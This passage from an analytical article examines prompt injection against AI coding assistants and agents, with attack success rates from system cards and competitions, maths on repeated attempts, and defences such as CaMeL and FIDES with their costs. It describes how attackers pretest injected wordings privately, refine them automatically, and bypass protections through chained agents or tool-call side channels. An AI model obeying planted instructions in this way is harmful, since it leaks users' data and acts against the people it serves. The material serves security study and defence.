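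The 2026 article reports results for the same versions of Cursor and Copilot as the original paper, so it doesn't test newer models. It also cites a reason to take poisoned instruction files seriously. The security firm Snyk scanned 3,984 agent skills, which are instruction files that users download to extend an agent, and found critical security issues in 13.4% of them.

### GitHub's comparison of three models

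Stepankin's tests are closer to cases where a stranger plants text, because his instructions reached the model as tool output. He misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, though Claude seemed the most resistant.

That was a researcher's observation, not a benchmark. It differs from the AIShellJack result for Copilot, where injections succeeded less often against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against Claude Sonnet 4. Both could be right, since Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better at resisting injections in tool output but not in rule files.

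All three models are now more than a year old. The most detailed figures for newer models come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model before release.

### One attempt or a hundred

An attack success rate in a system card means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, a security firm that several developers use. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker's success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

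If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the earlier formula for many readers of one page would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, especially at 100 attempts.

The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has *m* scenarios, and in scenario *i* each attempt succeeds with probability pᵢ. The average chance of a success within *k* attempts is then

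ASRₖ = (1/m) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

If an attack works half the time in one of ten test scenarios and never in the other nine, its average success rate for a single attempt is 5%. Even with unlimited attempts, it can't succeed in more than 10% of the scenarios. The figures for Opus 4.5 fall between this extreme and the results expected if every attempt were independent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed all 100 times in others.

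The same applies to text planted on a public page. When readers ask the model similar questions about the page, their requests resemble repeated attempts at one scenario. The injection may succeed against many of these readers or none, depending on how well the model resists it in that scenario.

The choice of attacks matters just as much. In one public red-teaming competition, where people attack systems with permission in order to find weaknesses, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models acting as agents in coding, computer use and other work with tools. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

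Opus 4.5 therefore has a success rate of 0.5%, 4.7% or 63%, depending on the test. The competition counted everyone's attempts, including bad ones, and an attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. Gray Swan's benchmark used attacks already known to be strong.

### The latest system cards

The table gives recent results from coding tests and from mixed tests that include coding. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on Anthropic's system cards. Those for Opus 5 come from the passage of its system card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

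| Model | Test | Attempts | Added safeguards | Success rate | Earlier model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Coding | 200 | No | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | No | 7.03% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | Yes | 2.09% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | – | 2.0% | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) |
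| GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Yes | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | – | 0.21% | 3.77% |

The first two rows don't necessarily show that Anthropic's models got worse, because the tests may have changed between the two cards. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Gray Swan's Shade tool, whose attacks adapt to the model. VentureBeat gives the rate for a single attempt with the model's reasoning turned on. A stronger attacker could account for the whole difference. The zero for Opus 4.6 also applied only to coding. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

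The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is sounder because Anthropic reports both results on the same benchmark. The injection success rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0% with 15 attempts, and from 0.5% to 0.2% with one. Schneier on Security reports that the best result among other developers' models was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark.

Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 scenarios for browser agents, which led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "Solved" is premature, because the result covers only those scenarios and attackers, and the Gray Swan attacks still occasionally succeeded.

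### Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the card. If Anthropic kept the Gray Swan benchmark unchanged, the rate for 15 attempts should be around 2% or lower. The company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model more resistant than Opus 5. But Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

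Haiku 5.5, a smaller model for quick and repetitive work, followed in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 resisted adaptive attackers in coding and computer use about as well as Anthropic's leading models. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when operating a graphical interface. These results are encouraging for coding, where developers may want a cheap model for routine tasks. Most of the tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products.

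Both cards also cover malicious requests from the user, which are easy to confuse with prompt injection. In Claude Code tests that included requests to write malware, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. Opus 5.5 did well on prompt injection but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

In the Amazon Q and Nx incidents, outsiders' code submitted its request as if it came from the user, so the refusal figures are more relevant there than injection rates.

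### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports two main tests of indirect prompt injection for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. One uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other (*GPT-Red*, 2026). Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23%, which appears to be the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks' success rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18.

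Because OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the improvement is weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attackers than to GPT-Red itself. Wallace and colleagues' 2024 tests have the same limitation. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it doesn't describe a similar split for prompt injection.

The other test, Gray Swan's, provides better evidence because the attacks came from outside OpenAI. It used 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions in early 2026. They covered coding, tool use and computer use, and aimed at harms such as theft or destruction of data. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a roughly threefold improvement that is much smaller than the 18-fold one. OpenAI says that safeguards were active for Astra but doesn't say so for GPT-5.6 Sol,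 so training may not explain the whole difference.

Even this test is limited, because Gray Swan selected the attacks from past competitions and nobody could revise them specifically for Astra. A fixed collection also gets easier as developers learn from it. OpenAI has already dropped two older prompt injection tests, one for connected services and one for search and function calls, because recent models score too high for the results to be informative.

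A third result in the card comes from a section on communication between agents. OpenAI gave a model a browsing task on a computer without internet access, where it could find a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra read or used the board in some runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical failure rate, but it shows how much worse a model can do when a test targets a particular weakness.

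Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable, even though both companies used a Gray Swan benchmark and allowed 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the set of attacks, the model's settings or the safeguards must have differed. Any of these differences could also have affected Astra's score. Opus 5 may well be more resistant than Astra, since it did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's own comparison, but how much more resistant is unknown.

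### Independent tests

Injection success rates can depend heavily on the attacker, as Claude Code shows. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of its Auto Mode, which replaces confirmation dialogs with an automatic safety check and has been the default since mid-August 2026. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded. Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

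If the 720 attempts in the first result were independent and a random sample of what attackers do, the absence of any successes would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the attempts repeat 72 scenarios, and repeats of the same scenario aren't independent. Counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4%. Neither limit covers attacks unlike any of the 72, and Rehberger seems to have found one.

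His attack is also a borderline case of prompt injection. Heaton says he didn't tell the model to do anything harmful, so there may have been no malicious instruction for it to ignore. The outside firm's result is a rate for a broad set of prepared scenarios, and Rehberger's is for one attack by a specialist looking for a gap, so neither is a general success rate for attacks on Claude Code. Attackers who can study a defence and revise their attacks generally succeed much more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest.

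The newest independent figures, from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, cover many more models. The tracker publicly compares models on 17 benchmarks and includes a test of whether any of 15 injection attacks succeeds. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

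Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so there's no sign that the partnership helped the model there.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, generally did worse than closed ones. This matters for coding assistants because one product can offer a choice of models. GitHub said in 2025 that VS Code supported several, including models running on the user's own machine, and that each might behave differently. Two programmers using the same editor, tools and confirmation dialogs could therefore have very different protection against injected text.

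Developers' rankings can also change quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in the public competition, while Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest in the tracker. The tests differ too much to measure how much Google's models have improved, but the older result is outdated evidence for avoiding Gemini.

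## Could better training alone have prevented these exploits?

Better training could have stopped many of the demonstrations, but it couldn't have guaranteed that they would fail. The argument that training isn't enough has four premises:

1. A model receives instructions and data as one text.
2. Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text but doesn't rule it out.
3. An attacker who fails can try again.
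4. One success can cause serious harm.

If all four premises are true, some attacks will eventually succeed, and only something outside the model can limit the damage. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner made a similar argument after their attack through GitHub's MCP server. But the premises aren't equally certain, and the fourth depends on choices that vendors and users make.

### Instructions and data in one text

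In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the usual comparison with SQL injection is too optimistic. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no built-in separation between instructions and data for programmers to enforce. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

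*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way. The proof combines three results. First, the model can't reliably recover where a passage came from. Second, untrusted text enters the computation that decides what the model does next. Third, a finite set of training examples can't guarantee the right response to instructions that can be worded in unlimited ways.

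The proof covers only architectures without an enforced separation, and the paper recommends building a model that has one. Methods such as AIR, which marks each token's privilege level at every layer, are a step in that direction. But a model trained with AIR still learns from examples how much weight to give the mark, so the separation is probably not enforced in the sense the proof requires.

Stopping every attack is also a very demanding standard. People read their instructions and other people's letters with the same eyes, and they can usually tell which is which. The first premise explains why nobody can promise an attack success rate of zero, but it doesn't establish how close to zero training can bring that rate.

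### How far training lowers the rate

The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that instruction-hierarchy training reduces the risk of injection but does not eliminate it. It adds that researchers have mostly evaluated this training on standalone models, not on deployed agents.

A low attack success rate on one test may not carry over to another. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, on two benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and 9.0% of the time on the paper's own, harder benchmark. The newest commercial models do better on some tests, as the previous section described, but their results also vary with the attacker.

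In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) rejects the argument that, since no safety measure is perfect, a low enough rate of successful attacks is acceptable. He says that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through. Whether he is right about a particular assistant depends on how many tries attackers get.

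### A hundred attempts

The earlier formula for many readers of one page also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each of which succeeds with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Making a model ten times as resistant means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a real gain if each attempt is slow, expensive or likely to get the attacker caught, but a much smaller one if a program can make the attempts overnight.

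The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. VS Code sets the temperature to zero, for example, so repeating a failed attempt may produce the same failure. In the extreme case, the wording of the planted text alone would determine the outcome. Suppose 1% of wordings work, and an attacker plants one chosen at random where 100 assistants will read it. There is then a 1% chance that all 100 obey, and otherwise none does. The average number that obey is one, as it would be with independent attempts, but the chance that at least one obeys falls from 63% to 1%.

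Training that lowers the average success rate of injected text to 1% helps users only if the attacker hasn't tested the text. An attacker with an account on the same product can try 100 different wordings in private, with a 63% chance of finding one that works, and plant only that one. The victim faces a text that has already succeeded, so the 1% average no longer describes the victim's risk. At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker would need to test about 700 wordings for an even chance of finding one that works. Victims' files and questions will differ from those in the test, so even a tested text won't work on everybody.

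Software can do the testing, and *SecPO* (2026) describes several kinds of automated attacker, including some that refine an injection over repeated tries. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) report that fixed attacks against their email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that kept adjusting the circumstances described in the email succeeded 96.7% of the time.

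Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures may reveal an early stage of it. These logs don't help the victim if the attacker practises on a private account instead of the victim's system, although the company that runs the model might notice.

### How much harm one success can do

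In CurXecute, the model had to follow the injected instructions only once before Cursor ran the attacker's command. The harm from one successful injection depends on what the assistant can read, change and send at that moment, not just on the model. An assistant confined to a machine with no secrets and no network connection could follow every injected instruction it read without leaking any data.

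The fourth premise is therefore true of many assistants as people run them, and a vendor can make it false without changing the model. David C tells developers to assume that an attacker could get direct access to any tool the model can use. He also passes on a rule, from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

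Once the assistant had read a public GitHub issue, the rule would limit it to a stranger's permissions. It could no longer open private repositories, which would have prevented the GitHub MCP server and CamoLeak leaks. But it also couldn't check whether a stranger's bug report affects private code.

With that qualification, the argument shows that developers shouldn't rely on training alone when an assistant can take dangerous actions, though better training might still have prevented some of the documented exploits.

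### What perfect ranking would have stopped

No training produces a model that always correctly identifies where each piece of text came from and never lets a lower-ranked source override or add to a higher-ranked one. But considering whether each exploit would have worked against such a model shows which exploits depended on the model's mistake.

| Exploit | Where the malicious instruction was | Result with perfect ranking |
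|---|---|---|
| Image leaks from Copilot Chat and GitLab Duo, and CamoLeak | Source code or a pull request | Prevented, if the product labels this text as coming from outside |
| Leak through GitHub's MCP server | A public issue | Prevented |
| Settings attacks on Copilot, Cursor, Amp and Kiro | Source files, a README or a Slack message | Prevented in the demonstrations |
| Google's Gemini CLI workflow | An issue copied into the prompt without a role label | Not prevented until Google labels the text |
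| Rule files in Copilot and Cursor | A project file the assistant should follow | Prevented only if the rule conflicts with the user's request |
| Amazon Q's tampered release | A request made in the user's name | Not prevented |
| Nx malware | A request made in the user's name | Not prevented |

Better ranking could therefore have prevented most of the exploits in published demonstrations, partly because researchers chose to look for planted text that a model would wrongly obey. Ranking couldn't have stopped the two incidents in which malicious prompts reached other people's machines, Amazon Q and Nx. Training models to refuse destructive requests from anyone might have helped there. Some assistants did refuse during the Nx attack.

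### When the user wants outside text followed

The sorting also depends on what the user asked for. Ranking instructions by source would have stopped the settings attacks as researchers demonstrated them, but it helps much less when a user asks the assistant to set up a project by following its README.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that describing prompt injection as instructions hidden in data misses this problem. In one of their examples, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The assistant needs to know whether the approval is real, not whether the email contains an instruction. If it ignores all such claims, it will also ignore the true ones.

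The test used 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that someone had already authorised a reply, and in the other it made an ordinary request for one. The assistant could send email. Some users asked it only to summarise their messages, in which case it should have sent nothing, and others asked it to reply.

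When the user wanted only a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. A version trained with SecAlign to resist injections did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. In a separate test of emails with human-written injections, neither model sent anything. But when asked to report suspicious content, the SecAlign version flagged only 54.6% of the injections, while the original flagged 89.8%.

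These results come from one trained model working with email, so other training against injection may not have this effect. But the results show that a model can learn to resist familiar attacks without getting better at judging what its user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest the training may have assumed a simpler situation, in which outside text never justifies an action.

They also argue informally that no fixed policy can escape the dilemma, because an attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such claims will block honest ones. The argument applies when the assistant can't check the claim. On GitHub it often can, because the platform records who wrote a comment and whether that person may change the code. If someone writes in an issue that a maintainer has approved a new package, the software can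 look for that approval, but it can't as easily check whether the package is needed to fix the bug.

### The case for training

Because training changes the model itself, it can lower the success rate of injections through issues, web pages, file names and chat messages at once, including routes that no researcher has reported and no vendor has patched. A patch usually closes one route in one product. Training also affects every product that uses the model, which matters because the same flaws kept turning up in competing assistants.

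Training can help with harms that permissions don't cover. Mayraz got two assistants to recommend malicious packages, which required no tool call. Controls on tool calls wouldn't prevent that, nor would they stop planted text from making a summary misleading.

Training may also reduce usefulness less than other defences do. In *AgentDyn*, Meta SecAlign completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo and 53.4% on the harder benchmark, where it did better than any other defence tested. The other defences ran on GPT-4o, and all of them did much worse on the harder benchmark than GPT-4o without a defence. Meta SecAlign is a different model, so some of its advantage may not come from its defence.

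In his post for GitHub, Stepankin expected that better models might eventually allow the editor to ask for fewer confirmations. Users might then pay more attention to the dialogs that remained. But removing confirmations increases what an attacker gains from the rare injection that works. If a vendor halves the success rate of injections but removes dialogs that would have stopped half of the successful ones, users are no safer.

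### Planning without reading the untrusted text

Other researchers have tried to keep injected instructions from causing harm, even when a model obeys them, by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by variable name and never receives its contents.

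CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds rules about where data may go. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
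3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email. Before sending anything, it checks whether the user's policy allows a message to that address, and it can ask the user if the address is unfamiliar.

An instruction in the email to delete the user's files would have no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. An injection could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's original design had no defence against this, but CaMeL adds one by checking the recipient.

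Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a similar system from Microsoft called FIDES. It labels each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from a mixture counts as untrusted. Let ℓ₀ be the label on the decision to call a tool, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels on the values passed to it. Under the strictest rule, the software allows a call with serious consequences only if

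ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

The symbol ⊔ combines labels and gives U if any of them is U. A second set of labels records who may read each piece of data, and the software blocks a message unless all its recipients may read the contents.

This would stop an assistant from doing anything important once it had read an issue written by a stranger, so FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables. FIDES can let through very small pieces of information, such as a yes or no answer from a quarantined model. Such an answer is too short to carry an instruction, but a false one can still lead the assistant to the wrong choice.

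These designs guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text can't add a tool call that the trusted plan doesn't contain. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an agent that operates a computer from a plan written in advance, with branches for different situations. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, but a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could steer the agent into a branch that clicked on it.

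*Twin Agent* (2026) adapts the idea to coding. One agent reads a GitHub issue and the repository, and a second agent writes the fix without seeing the issue. The first agent can pass the second a short hint at each step. The issue can still influence these hints, so the protection presumably depends on limiting the harm an attacker can do through them.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. Without any protection, 152 injections succeeded, compared with none under FIDES and its policies. The table compares how many tasks each agent completed without attacks. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads during the task.

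| Type of task | Unprotected agent | FIDES with policies | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

According to the FIDES paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent has to obey the same policies. FIDES's completion rate is 16 to 46 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent, which is what most users would otherwise run. A stronger model recovers some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

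Many of the failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks them because the file is untrusted. Task completion fell most in banking and Slack, where many tasks depend on what the agent reads. Coding assistants may also lose a lot, since they repeatedly read an error message, change the code and read the next error message. AgentDojo has no coding tasks, so the size of the loss in programming is a guess.

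Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss in the original tests as comparatively modest. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL's published code stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

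*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar loss on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where another system completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7. Many of those tasks require data to move in ways that no secure policy would allow. The paper proposes letting someone explicitly endorse a piece of untrusted data, which makes those tasks possible again but gives up some security.

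Looser controls can reduce performance less than strict ones. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls outside the model, and reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in interactive use. The researchers inserted malicious tool calls directly, as if the model had already been fooled, so their security results depend mainly on the checking software. In a separate comparison with another system, they observed no successful attacks on either. By contrast, Foerster and colleagues' stricter computer-use agent, which must plan everything in advance, kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

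In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who explain that such losses occur because their designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". Vendors sell coding assistants largely on the promise that they can do whatever a programmer needs, so an assistant built this way would be a noticeably different product.

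### Labels, policies and other settings

The guarantees hold only if someone has labelled the data correctly. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a vendor doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Rule files, for example, can be hard to label. If the vendor labels them trusted, a poisoned one can direct the assistant, but if they are untrusted, the assistant may be unable to follow a project's ordinary coding standards.

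CaMeL also needs policies, and its creators list writing and maintaining them among its limitations. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect large organisations with hundreds of connected services to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that CaMeL can't naturally express a requirement about a whole task, such as closing every incident ticket the agent opens, because it checks each tool call as it happens. Their extension checks the complete plan before the agent starts.

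Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three GPT-5.2 agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outside address.

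The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The fix reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

FIDES controls what the agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the order of its tool calls. Tallam and Miller describe a program that makes a harmless request as many times as the value of a secret number, so anyone who counts the requests learns the number. CamoLeak's sequence of image requests worked similarly.

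CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user's request is genuine, so they are weak against the same attacks as a perfectly trained model would be. In the Amazon Q release, the malicious prompt arrived as the user's request, so a privileged model would have planned the deletions itself and a label-based rule would have treated the request as trusted. A policy that always required approval for mass deletion could have helped, but only if the intruder's code could not disable it.
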